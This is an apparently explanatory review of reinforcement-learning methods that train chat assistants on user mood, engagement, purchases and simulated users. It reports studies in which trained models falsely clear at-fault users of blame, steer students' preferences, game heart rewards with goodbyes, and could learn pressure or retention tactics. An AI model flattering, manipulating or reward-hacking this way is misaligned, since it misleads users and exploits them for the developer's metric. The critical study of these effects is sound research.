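The best version lost little ability on other tasks, with accuracy on a set of mathematics problems falling from 77.8% to 76.6%. However, training and testing used the same kind of simulated user, and the model had instructions to improve its friend's mood or bring the two of them closer.

During training, praise and what Wang and colleagues call deep empathy became much more common, while advice stayed rare. They describe this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. But their deep empathy category includes agreeing with the user's view and telling a story from the supporter's own life, which a language model can only invent. We therefore can't tell from the overall increase how much came from understanding the user better.

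Wang and colleagues' main safeguard is to vary what users want. The 500 training users have eight different hidden goals, so no single style should please them all. For example, 66 want the assistant to agree that they were not at fault, 57 want praise, 58 want useful advice, and 66 want help reflecting on what they did. In principle, flattery should lower the mood of a user who wants criticism. But the appendix reports that the default simulated user may respond well to general encouragement that doesn't address its goal. Training with a stricter simulator, which rewards only replies that address the goal, produced weaker models. The best of them averaged 66.4. When the strict simulator also ran the test, it averaged 44.7, compared with 59.6 for the model trained with the default simulator. Wang and colleagues suggest that a demanding user gives a weak model too little feedback to learn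 from. The paper's main text has no ethics statement and doesn't discuss whether the reward encourages undeserved agreement.

### Some users want agreement, and everyone gets more of it

*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly by training Qwen2.5-7B in RLVER's environment, with a different model playing the users, and varying only the share of users who privately want validation, meaning agreement or praise. That share is 24.6% in the original mix. The test used 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Two judge models recorded how often a reply cleared the poster of blame without naming any fault.

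Before training, the model cleared 34% of the writers whom readers had found at fault. Training without validation-seekers left that figure at 34–36%. Each 10-point increase in the percentage of validation-seekers raised it by 3 or 4 points.

The model might have become worse at recognising fault, or merely readier to excuse it. Signal-detection theory separates the two. Let $H$ be the share of blameless writers that the model clears and $F$ the share of at-fault writers, and let $z$ convert a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve:

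$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

A higher $d'$ means the model separates the groups better, and a lower $c$ means it clears people more readily. Raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to half lowered $c$ by 0.46 under one judge and 0.69 under the other, while $d'$ did not fall. The untrained model cleared 61% of blameless writers and 34% of the others. With $d'$ unchanged, the smaller drop in $c$ would raise those rates to 77% and 52%. The model would still clear blameless writers more often, but it would also tell about half of the people at fault that they did nothing wrong.

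Asking the model to tell them if they were wrong made little difference for at-fault writers. The share it cleared of blame rose by 11 percentage points among those who asked and 13 among those who made no request. The model wasn't told who wanted validation, so it gave more of it to everyone. When the researchers revealed each user's goal during training, the model cleared at least 96% of writers who sought validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the rest. Williams and colleagues' model similarly singled out susceptible users.

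In one comparison, replacing the mood score with an outside model's rating of the whole dialogue did not remove the problem. The rater had access to neither the user's goal nor the mood score, and its instructions didn't mention agreement. The agent still cleared at-fault writers who asked for honesty 13 points more often when half the users were validation-seekers than when none were, compared with a 17-point increase under the mood reward. The rater could read the user's reactions, and its ratings correlated with the mood scores at 0.76.

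Zhang and colleagues also tested models that other teams had released. RLVER's GRPO model cleared at-fault writers who asked for honesty 3 to 6 percentage points more often than its base model did, depending on the judge. Kardia-R1, another empathy model, cleared them 64% of the time, compared with 30% for its base model. These models differ from their base models in data and algorithm as well as reward, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment. The controlled experiment is also limited, because it used mainly one small model and no real users.

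Other developers score the assistant's empathy instead of the user's mood. *Echo-N1* adds two such scores, as *Echo-N1* (2025) sets out:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{empathy}} + R_{\text{humanlike}}$$

It is unclear whether this avoids the problem. Two released models were trained with a third party's empathy score. According to both judges, the smaller model told more at-fault writers that they were not at fault than its base model did. The larger model showed a small increase according to only one judge.

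Zhang and colleagues tried penalizing agreement, which worked in some training runs and failed in others. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes a penalty on echoing the user's emotion. It applies when the emotional similarity between message and reply exceeds 0.3, and equals a tenth of the excess, so a similarity of 0.8 gives a penalty of 0.05. Because this targets tone rather than agreement, a cheerful "you did nothing wrong" to a miserable user could avoid the penalty, while a sad but honest reply might be penalized.

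### The case for comfort

People who confide in a friend often want comfort more than a plan, and an assistant that answers grief with a numbered list has misunderstood them. The SAGE paper treats users' feelings after a conversation as the most authentic feedback on it. Its scenarios involve the support that friends and family give, not professional counselling. If a user wants to feel less alone and does by the end of the conversation, a reward based on mood reinforces the help they wanted.

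Human ratings provide some evidence that this training helps. *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* (Wei, Jiang et al., 2026) applied RLVER's method to the newer Qwen3-8B. Three people rated conversations from 100 scenarios without knowing which model had produced them. On a scale from 0 to 4 covering empathy, relevance, helpfulness and coherence, the average rose from 2.3 to 3.0. It reached 3.5 when training used the same emotion reward but favoured practice conversations with kinds of user that the model satisfied about half the time. The raters read other people's conversations, so they could judge whether a reply seemed supportive but not whether it helped.

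Agreeing with the user doesn't always raise the score. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, a simulated illustrator complains that her partner dismisses her work. The RLVER model joins her in attacking him, and her mood score falls from 40 to 10. Wei and colleagues' own model acknowledges the work behind her drawings and helps her think about what she expects from the relationship, and her score rises to 98. The better reply earned the higher reward because the simulator had given her a hidden need for recognition and reflection. If it had made her want to hear that everything was her partner's fault, the attack would have earned more.

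A person's needs can also change during a conversation. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a user who first needs reassurance, then understanding, and finally guidance. A final mood score can reflect this change if the simulated user stops responding to reassurance after receiving enough of it. But the score doesn't account for anything that happens after the conversation. If the assistant wrongly tells someone they weren't to blame for a quarrel, they may go home and continue it, and the reward will be the same.

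### A bonus for learning about the user

*Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds a bonus for learning about the user to multi-turn RLHF, because an assistant can't adapt to someone it knows nothing about. The paper uses the Education Dialogue environment from the MTPO experiments, with simulated students who prefer either stories or hands-on activities and a teacher who isn't told which.

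A separate model, Gemma 7B, reads the conversation and gives a probability to each type of student. Write $b_h(u^*)$ for the probability that it gives to the student's true type $u^*$ before reply $h$. The simplest bonus is the rise in that probability once the student has answered:

$$r_h^{\text{curiosity}} = b_{h+1}(u^*) - b_h(u^*)$$

If a question about how the student likes to learn raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the bonus is 0.4. Wan and colleagues multiply it by 9 before adding it to the ordinary reward. They also tried the rise in the logarithm of the probability, the probability itself at every turn, and a measure based on entropy, which rewards the classifier's certainty whether or not it is right. Gemini 1.5 Pro compared the resulting lessons with those of a teacher trained without a bonus. The table shows how often each version won:

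| Bonus | Better adapted to the student | Better lesson overall |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in probability of the true type | 75.25% | 40.25% |
| Rise in its logarithm | 74% | 57.5% |
| Probability of the true type, at every turn | 63% | 40.5% |
| Certainty about any type, at every turn | 48.25% | 64.75% |

The logarithmic version did well on both measures. Rewarding the probability at every turn led the teacher to prolong lessons, since each extra turn earned another reward. Rewarding only increases in the probability removed that incentive.

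Wan and colleagues treat the bonuses for increases as potential-based shaping, which should speed up learning without changing the best policy. But in a lesson that ends after a few turns, the bonuses add up to the final probability minus the initial one, so a teacher who has identified the student receives more total reward than one who hasn't. This can change the best policy unless the developer subtracts the final amount.

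### When the teacher changes the student

The version trained for certainty gave the best lessons by the general standard but the worst for students who liked stories. It won 0.5% of comparisons on adaptation with those students, compared with 96% with students who liked hands-on work. In one printed lesson, the student asks for a story about a video-game character. The teacher replies, "I actually prefer hands-on learning too", and proposes experiments. The student then agrees, saying, "I learn best when I can actually do things."

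Wan and colleagues use the term "controlling behavior" for when the teacher makes the classifier certain by steering every student towards one type. They attribute this partly to the ordinary reward, which does not depend on the kind of lesson the student prefers, and conclude that the bonus must depend on the student's true type.

Invented numbers show why. Suppose the classifier gives hands-on work a probability of 0.6 and stories 0.4, and the student in fact prefers stories. The teacher can ask, after which the classifier is 95% sure of stories, or talk the student into hands-on work, after which it is 95% sure of that. The bonus depends on when someone records the student's preference:

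| Teacher's reply | Preference recorded beforehand | Preference recorded afterwards | Certainty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what the student prefers | +0.55 | +0.55 | +0.47 |
| Talks the student into hands-on work | −0.35 | +0.35 | +0.47 |

The teacher loses reward for changing the user's preference if that preference was recorded before the conversation. If it is recorded afterwards, the teacher is rewarded for a successful change as if it had predicted the preference correctly. When the reward depends only on certainty, asking about the preference and persuading the user to adopt one score equally well, so the ordinary reward determines which the teacher favors.

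### Rewards for a complete profile

Two other systems build a written profile of the user. Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users*, introduced RLPA, in which GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a fixed profile and reveals it gradually. At every turn, the assistant writes both a reply and its current guess $\hat{\mathcal{P}}_h$ at the true profile $\mathcal{P}$. The profile reward is an F1 score:

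$$R_h^{\text{profile}} = \frac{2\,|\hat{\mathcal{P}}_h \cap \mathcal{P}|}{|\hat{\mathcal{P}}_h| + |\mathcal{P}|}$$

If the profile has ten entries and the assistant lists four, three of them correct, the reward is 6/14, or 0.43. A judge adds a second reward if the reply fits the guessed profile and meets standards such as relevance and naturalness. On a benchmark of personalised conversation, a 3B model scored 73.4 out of 100 after this training, compared with 45.3 after DPO and 8.0 before. It scored 52.7 with kinds of profile information absent from its training.

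PersonalAgent, from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues*, learns from recorded conversations instead. It reads one user message at a time, together with the profile so far, and adds what it infers. The total reward is a weighted sum over the turns:

$$R_{\text{final}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \omega_h R_h$$

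A judge awards the full $R_h = 1$ only if the inference is complete, informative, consistent and free of invented details, and gives partial credit for the right format. The weights $\omega_h$ were equal in the experiments. A further stage trains the model to detect when the profile lacks necessary information and to request it. On a test of this skill, accuracy rose from 34.7% to 68.4%, while the best alternative reached 54.2%. PersonalAgent had trained on other examples from the same dataset, which gave it an advantage over the alternatives that relied on prompts alone.

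RLPA's reward uses F1, which combines precision and recall, so every correct profile entry raises the score, whether or not the assistant needs it to help the user. An entry learned early counts again at each later turn. This creates an incentive to draw out personal information as fast as possible, and a simulated user instructed to reveal its profile has no privacy to protect. Wan and colleagues' second task, recommending exercise, suggests a narrower design. Its users have 20 attributes, but only five affect the recommendation, and the classifier has to predict only the recommendation, so the assistant gets no reward for learning someone's religion or political views.

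PersonalAgent's inference reward can't encourage the agent to draw information out of users, because the users' turns are recorded and don't change in response to what it says. Even so, its profile template has more than 300 subcategories, including medical history, income and family structure. The PersonalAgent paper states that no potential risks have been identified so far. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their user types are simplified, and leave privacy, transparency and bias to future work.

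### The four questions, and what changes in use

| | RLVER | Curiosity bonus | RLPA | PersonalAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the user's messages respond? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, they come from recordings |
| Who scores the conversation? | The simulated user | A classifier, by the probability it gives to the true type, plus a model that rates lessons | A comparison with the true profile, plus a judge | A judge that knows the true profile |
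| Is the goal fixed beforehand? | The user's wish is, but the score is their mood | The student's type is | The profile is | The profile is |
| How far ahead does the reward look? | To the end | To the end, with a bonus after each answer | To the end, with rewards at every turn | To the end of the recording |

RLVER gives the policy the strongest incentive of the four to change the user's state. Any reply that raises the reported mood earns the same reward, whether by understanding the user, reassuring them or agreeing with something false. The profile rewards are safer in training because the simulator keeps the correct answer fixed, so the policy can't gain by changing the user to match its guess.

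Real users have no such record. A developer continuing to train on live conversations would have to ask people about themselves, probably after the assistant had influenced their answers, or reward only the assistant's certainty about them. Either choice would again reward the assistant for making users more predictable. A reward based on mood would also need a substitute measure, such as ratings or return visits.

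A stored profile can also influence a user's preferences without any further training. An assistant that has noted a student's preference for hands-on lessons may stop offering stories, which gives the student less chance to discover that they like them. PersonalAgent is meant to keep its profile across sessions, and its developers tested whether it still remembered a preference after thousands of words of unrelated conversation. They did not test how the profile affects users' later preferences.

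## Learning from the outcomes of deployed conversations

Developers cannot directly measure real users' moods, but they can record whether users of a deployed assistant buy something, ask for a different answer, or come back the next day. Meta and some makers of companion chatbots have built rewards from such records. Training then favours whatever replies make the rewarded user action more likely.

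### From a log of purchases to a score for each reply

Iterative Policy Optimization (IterPO), which Meta researchers first published in 2025 as Iterative PPO, is for assistants that have an outcome to bring about, such as a purchase or a resolved support case. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative GRPO*, the latest version, start from a practical difficulty. Real users aren't available to answer every reply that a model tries out in training, and simulated users are hard to build faithfully. But companies already deploy a model for days or weeks, log what happens and retrain it on the log. IterPO fits into that routine:

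1. Deploy the current model and log whole conversations with their outcomes.
2. Calculate the discounted return of every reply in the log.
3. Fit a Q-function to these returns. This is a network that reads a transcript and a reply and predicts the return.
4. Have the model write several new replies to each logged transcript, score them with the Q-function, and use GRPO to make the better ones more probable.
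5. Deploy the new model and start again.

Suppose a customer buys something after the assistant's fifth reply, and the purchase counts as a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value in the experiments, the fifth reply has a return of 1 and the fourth 0.9. The first has

$$G_1 = 0.9^4 \times 1 \approx 0.66$$

If the customer had bought after the second reply, the first reply would have had a return of 0.9. In a conversation without a purchase, every reply gets a return of 0.

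It is hard to tell from one log entry whether the first reply helped, because the customer may have arrived ready to buy. The Q-function averages over many conversations, so it predicts a higher return for a kind of opening only if purchases follow it more often or sooner.

REFUEL and CollabLLM sample the rest of a conversation to see how a reply affects it. IterPO predicts that effect instead, so training doesn't need a person or model to play the user. The eight replies in each group also respond to the same transcript, so GRPO can compare them directly.

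### Why better single replies add up

The Q-function scores each reply on the assumption that the old model will write the rest of the conversation, but after the update the new model writes it. Jiang and colleagues prove that the new model's average total reward over whole conversations is still at least as high as the old model's, whatever the opening, if its replies have at least as high a Q-value on average at every point in every conversation. This holds because the new model's later replies are also at least as good as the old model's.

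Real training meets that condition only roughly. A second theorem allows for errors:

$$V^{\pi'}(s_1) - V^{\pi}(s_1) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi) - \delta_s - 2\epsilon_Q\big]$$

The left side is the gain in expected return. On the right, $\epsilon_Q$ is the largest error in the Q-function and $\delta_s$ is how far the update falls short of the best possible one. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the fraction in front is 10. The experiments had no KL penalty, so $\beta$ was 0 and the right side can never be positive. So the theorem only limits how much worse the new model can get, and only loosely. An error of 0.01 in the Q-function allows expected return to drop by 0.2, about as much as IterPO improved it in its sales environment.

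The Q-function also learns only from replies that the deployed model gave. If that model nearly always answers in the same way, predictions about other replies are guesses. Jiang and colleagues suggest deploying a more varied model, for instance one told to pick its tone, length and use of emoji at random. The returns then measure how conversations go with the varied model instead of the one in training, and correcting for this takes a more complicated estimation method.

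How much a model's behavior varies in deployment also affects which kinds of influence it can learn through training. If the model never hurries customers, the data will contain no purchases that the Q-function can credit to hurrying. Such purchases may well appear if the model tries out random personalities on real customers.

### Six negotiations with simulated partners

The published experiments include no real users. An intermediate version, *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative RLHF*, used environments modelled on sales conversations, and the latest version uses six negotiations. Qwen2.5-7B plays one side and a fixed language model plays the other. In the Craigslist environment, the trained agent sells second-hand goods to a customer played by the same Qwen model without the training. The reward is 0 if the two sides don't agree. Otherwise it depends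 on how good the deal is for the trained agent, measured for example by the sale price as a share of the asking price.

Each training run had four rounds of 400 conversations. The table gives the average discounted return after the last round, on scenarios that were not part of the training:

| Environment | What the agent negotiates | Before training | IterPO | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
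| Craigslist | The price of an item it is selling | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Ultimatum | The division of a sum of money | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Deal or No Deal | The division of books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| CaSiNo | The division of camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Job Interview | The terms of a job, as the recruiter | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Alliance | The terms of a joint project | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

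In their main comparison, Jiang and colleagues compare each method at the round where it did best on the training scenarios. By that measure, IterPO came first in five of the six environments, all except CaSiNo. After the last round it came first in four, because its score in Alliance had dropped.

In CaSiNo, IterPO lost to a version of KTO that treats every reply in a conversation as good if the two sides agreed and as bad if they didn't, regardless of how good the deal was. This may have suited CaSiNo because agreement was harder to reach there. Even after four rounds, IterPO's agents reached agreement in only about 76% of their training negotiations, compared with 87% or more in the other environments. With a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, IterPO was far ahead in Job Interview and Alliance, about level with the best alternative in three environments, and far behind KTO in CaSiNo.

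To measure what looking ahead contributes, Jiang and colleagues also ran the same procedure with a discount factor of 0, so that a reply gets credit only for an immediate reward. On Craigslist this made almost no difference (0.54 against 0.55). A seller there has little to plan beyond naming a good price and closing the deal. In Deal or No Deal, the version with a discount factor of 0 was only slightly behind in its best round but fell to 0.36 by the end, with large differences between runs.

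Alliance is an odd test of bargaining. The instructions tell each side that the other probably wants the opposite, but the scenarios are generated so that the first option on every issue is best for both. An agent could do very well by learning to always propose the first option.

### Saying less and asking more

Jiang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 compare 300 pairs of conversations, each pair using the same scenario before and after training. On Craigslist, the trained seller made 1.15 concessions per conversation, down from 1.69, and offered to split the difference in 9% of conversations, down from 31%.

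In two environments, the agents became more guarded. In Deal or No Deal, the agent revealed what its items were worth to it in 57% of conversations, down from 71%, and used something its partner had said about the partner's preferences in 91%, up from 83%. The trained recruiter in Job Interview disclosed which issues mattered most to it in 11% of conversations, down from 25%. It also learned to give way on the issues the candidate cared about while holding firm on those worth more to itself. Such concessions rose from 52% to 80%.

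In one scenario, the two sides had three books, a hat and two balls to divide. The agent valued each book and ball at 2 points and the hat at nothing, while the partner valued the hat at 6, each ball at 2 and the books at nothing. Before training, both sides explained their preferences, then got lost in calculations and never reached a deal. After training, the partner said it wanted the hat and at least one ball. The agent offered exactly that, keeping the books and the other ball, and the partner accepted. Each side got 8 of a possible 10 points.

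In these environments, the partner's instructions specify its values, so the agent can't change what the partner wants. It can only discover those values and control what the partner learns in return. This is ordinary behaviour between negotiators, and Jiang and colleagues compare it to tactics known from research on bargaining. But a shopper who asks an assistant for advice may not realise they are negotiating.

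### When the reward is a purchase

The four questions about a training method have less reassuring answers in the setting IterPO is designed for than they did for CollabLLM. The people in the log are real and are responding to the deployed assistant. They also determine the score by buying or leaving. The goal is fixed beforehand, but it is the company's goal, and the customer may only have come to compare prices. The reward covers the conversation through to its end and loses a tenth of its value with every turn.

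The assistant receives a reward of 1 when someone who wanted a warm coat buys one, but also when it talks someone who was just looking into buying a coat they will regret. Car Dealer had the same ambiguity, but its customers were simulated. The Q-function reads the whole transcript before it scores a reply, so it can also learn which approach works on which kind of customer, as Williams and colleagues' model did with simulated users.

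Discounting favours replies that lead to a reward sooner. In an invented example, a shopper asks about a jacket. If the assistant asks what the jacket is for, half of shoppers buy it after the third reply. If it mentions that only two are left, 45% buy at once. With a discount factor of 0.9, the question has a Q-value of $0.5 \times 0.9^2 = 0.405$ and the warning about stock has 0.45, so training favours the warning even though it sells fewer jackets. The question would have the higher Q-value only if the discount factor were above about 0.95. If some of the customers who bought at once return the jacket a week later, the developer will still have logged a sale, unless they waited before recording the outcome.

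The agents in the negotiation experiments also learned to finish quickly. By the last round, conversations in most environments had shrunk to between three and five turns. The reward without discounting rose in all six environments, so the agents were not simply giving up value to finish early. Much of the time they saved had gone on repeated arithmetic and on proposals that led nowhere, but a real customer may use the extra turns to think.

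Jiang and colleagues describe how a company would run the method as a series of A/B tests, giving different users different versions of the assistant and tracking "the number of purchases". The earlier Iterative PPO version was about online shopping, and in its conclusion the team mentions that it was already experimenting with an agent on live traffic. In the appendices of the latest version, they cover proofs, prompts, settings and bargaining behaviour, but don't treat any of this as a risk to users. In the conference checklist, they answer "No" when asked whether they discuss positive and negative societal impacts, explaining that this is foundational research on synthetic benchmarks and that they foresee no direct harms beyond those common to research on aligning language models.

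### Hearts from Meta AI users

Other teams have reported results with real users, though mostly with simpler algorithms and different signals. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would attach a heart emoji to a reply from Meta's chatbot. They combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety to train a 70B Llama model.

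Users give about one heart per thousand messages. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention. Among new users, a rate of hearts 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. People who like the chatbot probably both give more hearts and come back more often, so this correlation doesn't show that earning more hearts brings users back.

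In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, a small weight on hearts increased them by 9.7%, and a larger weight increased them by 28%, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128. The helpfulness score fell by 4% with the small weight and 16% with the larger one. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The model also learned to say goodbye more often. People often give a heart to close a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. With the larger weight, the share of the model's messages containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. In one example, the user greets the chatbot and it replies that it was nice chatting with them. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

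The reward covers only the user's reaction to a single reply. A reply therefore gets no credit for setting up a reaction several turns later, but its reward still depends on how the user feels at that moment. Han and colleagues found that their heart predictor sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely send a heart to an assistant that has just refused a request. They relied on the safety reward to correct this. They treat the goodbyes as reward hacking, and suggest counting hearts only for replies that already score well on helpfulness. They would like to try other signals next, including retention and trust.

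### Longer chats and return visits

Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, had rewarded engagement directly two years earlier. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained small reward models to predict whether the user would keep chatting after a reply and whether they would press the button for a different answer. The chatbot, an unchanged 6B model, wrote four replies each time, and the app showed the one with the highest predicted engagement.

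The best reward models made conversations up to 70% longer. A separate test ran for 30 days and compared three versions with a chatbot that had no reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

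The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points. Of the three versions, the one that lengthened conversations most was the worst at bringing people back, so time spent chatting is a poor measure of whether people want to return. The version that avoided replies people rejected brought more people back and hardly lengthened conversations.

Irvine and colleagues regard engagement as the purpose of a social chatbot. Neither they nor their reward distinguishes between people who came back because they enjoyed the chats and people who found it hard to stop. Choosing the best of four replies limits how far the chatbot can move towards whatever keeps people talking. They planned to later train the chatbot itself on its latest conversations, which would remove that limit.

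Kaon's *From Single-Turn RLHF to Temporal Preference Learning*, a more recent but undated page on the company's website, openly sets the goal of "earning the next session". The reward combines reading time, continued chatting and return visits. Kaon reports that one experiment increased the time users spent chatting by 22.5% and the share of new users who came back on the seventh day by 14.6%. The page gives no details of the comparison group, and no one has independently checked these figures.

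Kaon also describes three safeguards. Reading time counts only if a reply passes a separate quality score, to discourage padding. The training doesn't penalise conversations that end naturally, so the model has less reason to talk people out of leaving. If time spent rises while return visits fall, the company goes back to the previous version. These safeguards protect against a model that wastes people's time and so drives them away. They would do little about a companion that brings people back by making them feel responsible for it, since well-written, varied appeals to that feeling could pass the quality score and the return visits would count as successes.

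A retention reward therefore gives the assistant an incentive to leave something unfinished for tomorrow, whereas IterPO's discounted purchase reward gives it an incentive to settle the matter now. Either may suit the user, depending on what they want from the conversation.

### Learning from what users correct

Users' replies to disappointing answers are a less risky source of feedback. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), also from Meta, uses WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of the user messages retried an earlier request with some feedback, such as asking for more detail, while only about 1% expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83% of user messages were such retries. This suggests that in long conversations with a general assistant, the user often still hasn't got what they asked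 for, and a reward for length would count those conversations as successes.

The first method shows a model its unsatisfactory reply and the user's complaint, and has it write a better reply. DPO then trains the model to prefer the new version. The second method handles requests without a complaint. It summarises the user's past conversations in a short profile, samples 64 replies, and pairs the replies that a reward model rates as the best and worst fit for the profile. Ten people compared the trained models' replies with those of the original Llama 3.1 8B. They preferred the trained model's reply in 72.6% of cases for the first method and 74.0% for the second.

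With the first method, user feedback improved the win rate on real users' requests by 23.4 points when a filter removed low-quality examples, but by only 2.5 points without the filter. Some users give harmful feedback or contradict their own earlier request. The filter relies on reward models, so users' complaints suggest improvements, but the reward models determine which examples are kept.

Neither method rewards the model for what a user does next, because no user sees the new replies during training. This protection comes from using a fixed collection of old conversations. Jin and colleagues want to move beyond such collections, and they expect major gains from a deployed model that keeps learning from its own users. But such a model would receive fewer complaints if it taught its users to expect less.

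## What simulated users teach the assistant

Few of the methods described so far train on live users. REFUEL, CollabLLM and RLVER all use a language model to play the user. That model determines which user states the assistant encounters in training and how a user in each state responds to a reply. The assistant can't learn to handle a kind of user it never encounters, and it may learn tricks that work only on simulated users.

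Take the grant applicant again, with invented ratings. A user who accepts that a rough draft is enough rates the conversation 0.9, and one who resists the persuasion rates it 0.2. Asking a clarifying question earns 0.8 with everyone. If a share $p$ of users give way, trying to persuade them has a Q-value of

$$0.9p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.7p$$

which exceeds 0.8 when $p$ is above about 0.86. With a simulator that gives way 95% of the time, persuasion is worth 0.87 and training favours it, even if only 60% of real people would give way and its true value is 0.62. A simulator that never gives way has the opposite error, and the assistant won't learn persuasion even if it would work on nearly everyone. A perfectly realistic simulator gives persuasion its true value, but this doesn't protect users if they really are easy to persuade.

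### Three kinds of simulated user

The most common method is prompted role-play, in which a developer tells an ordinary chat model to act as a user with a certain goal. It needs no human data, but chat models have learned to be helpful and clear, which users often aren't. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. The same GPT-5.5 agent completed 63.6% of tasks with real users and 82–84% when leading chat models played the user. With simulators built for the purpose, its completion rate was within about ten percentage points of its rate with real users.

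Developers train a second kind of simulator on real conversations to predict the user's next message instead of the assistant's. They usually also give it a short description of what the user wants, so that they can choose the task.

*MUSE* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller description of the user. It builds a profile for each of 9,776 Chinese conversations by having a model play the user from a draft profile, comparing the result with the real conversation, and correcting the draft. In one conversation, a lawyer asks for video scripts and complains that they are dull. The lawyer mentions a real success, helping a friend recover 20,000 yuan in unpaid wages, only at the end. The first profile listed this case as background, so a simulated lawyer might have mentioned it at once. In the corrected profile, the lawyer doesn't mention it until the fourth of five stages.

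Liu and colleagues trained the simulator on users' messages, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for sounding human, keeping to its profile and following the conversation. The second step raised a judge's average score for whole conversations from 0.68 to 0.84. They evaluated the simulator but did not use it to train an assistant.

The third kind of simulated user also rates its own satisfaction, and developers can use these ratings as the reward. RLVER's mood score came from a prompted model, but developers can also train a simulator on records of real conversations to give ratings.

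### One assistant, four simulated users

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether the choice of simulator matters to real people. They trained copies of the same 3B model against four simulated users, all built on the same 14B model:

- The first follows role-play instructions adapted from CollabLLM's.
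- The second opens with a real user's first message, then role-plays.
- The third does the same but varies its personality, and may be impatient, careless with spelling or prone to digressions.
- The fourth learned from the users' side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations.

Everything else stayed the same. Each conversation had up to five exchanges, and the reward was the average of two judge models' helpfulness ratings. The judges, but not the assistant, saw a summary of what the user wanted.

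For the human test, 283 people wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two assistants at once. They saw the two replies side by side, chose the better one and continued from it, for at least five turns. Suh and colleagues also tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real users, each with a checklist of requirements. Three models that were not used in training judged these replies.

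| Simulated user in training | WildBench requirements met | Wins against the untrained assistant, WildBench | Wins against the untrained assistant, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – | – |
| Role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-play after a real first message | 56.6% | 59.9% | Not tested |
| The same, with varied personalities | 57.7% | 61.3% | Not tested |
| Trained on human messages | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.1% |

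Training against the basic role-player raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But people showed no clear preference between the trained and untrained assistants, choosing the trained one 50.6% of the time (margin of error ±4.2 points). They preferred the assistant trained against the human-based simulator in 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% of comparisons with the one trained against the role-player (both ±3.8 points).

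This shows that a large gain in reward with a role-playing model can bring almost no benefit to people. It does not overturn CollabLLM's own results with people, because CollabLLM used a different model to play the user and a different reward, and its assistant first learned from conversations generated by GPT-4o.

Participants often called the role-play-trained assistant's replies thorough but stiff and full of bullet points, and the other assistant's replies more personal. On WildBench, the human-based simulator helped most with open-ended work, such as creative writing, where the assistant trained with it met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements than the role-play-trained one. The two assistants showed no clear difference in mathematics and coding.

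A stronger chat model did not make role-play more useful. When Suh and colleagues switched the third role-player to a newer 32B model, the trained assistant's WildBench win rate against the untrained one rose only from 61.3% to 63.3%, which could be chance. By contrast, enlarging the human-based simulator from 7B to 32B raised the rate from 67.9% to 75.0%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger chat model writes more fluently but not more like a user.

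They also trained an assistant without any simulator, by having the same judges rate single replies to stored WildChat conversations. On WildBench, this assistant beat all three assistants trained with role-played users and tied with the one trained against the human-based simulator. WildBench suits this method because it also tests single replies to stored conversations. Even so, a developer who has only a prompted chat model to play the user might do better with single-reply training on real conversations.

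The win rates from the human test show which replies people like, but not how a whole conversation with one assistant influences a person. Each conversation continued from whichever reply the participant preferred, so an assistant was often continuing a conversation that the other assistant had partly written.

### Tests with unfamiliar simulated users

Human tests are expensive, so Suh and colleagues also paired each assistant with simulators it had not met in training. One of these learned from a later set of WildChat conversations, mostly with newer versions of ChatGPT. The table shows judges' scores out of 100, which are comparable only within a row because cooperative users lead to higher scores for every assistant:

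| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with basic role-play | Trained with the human-based simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Human-based | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
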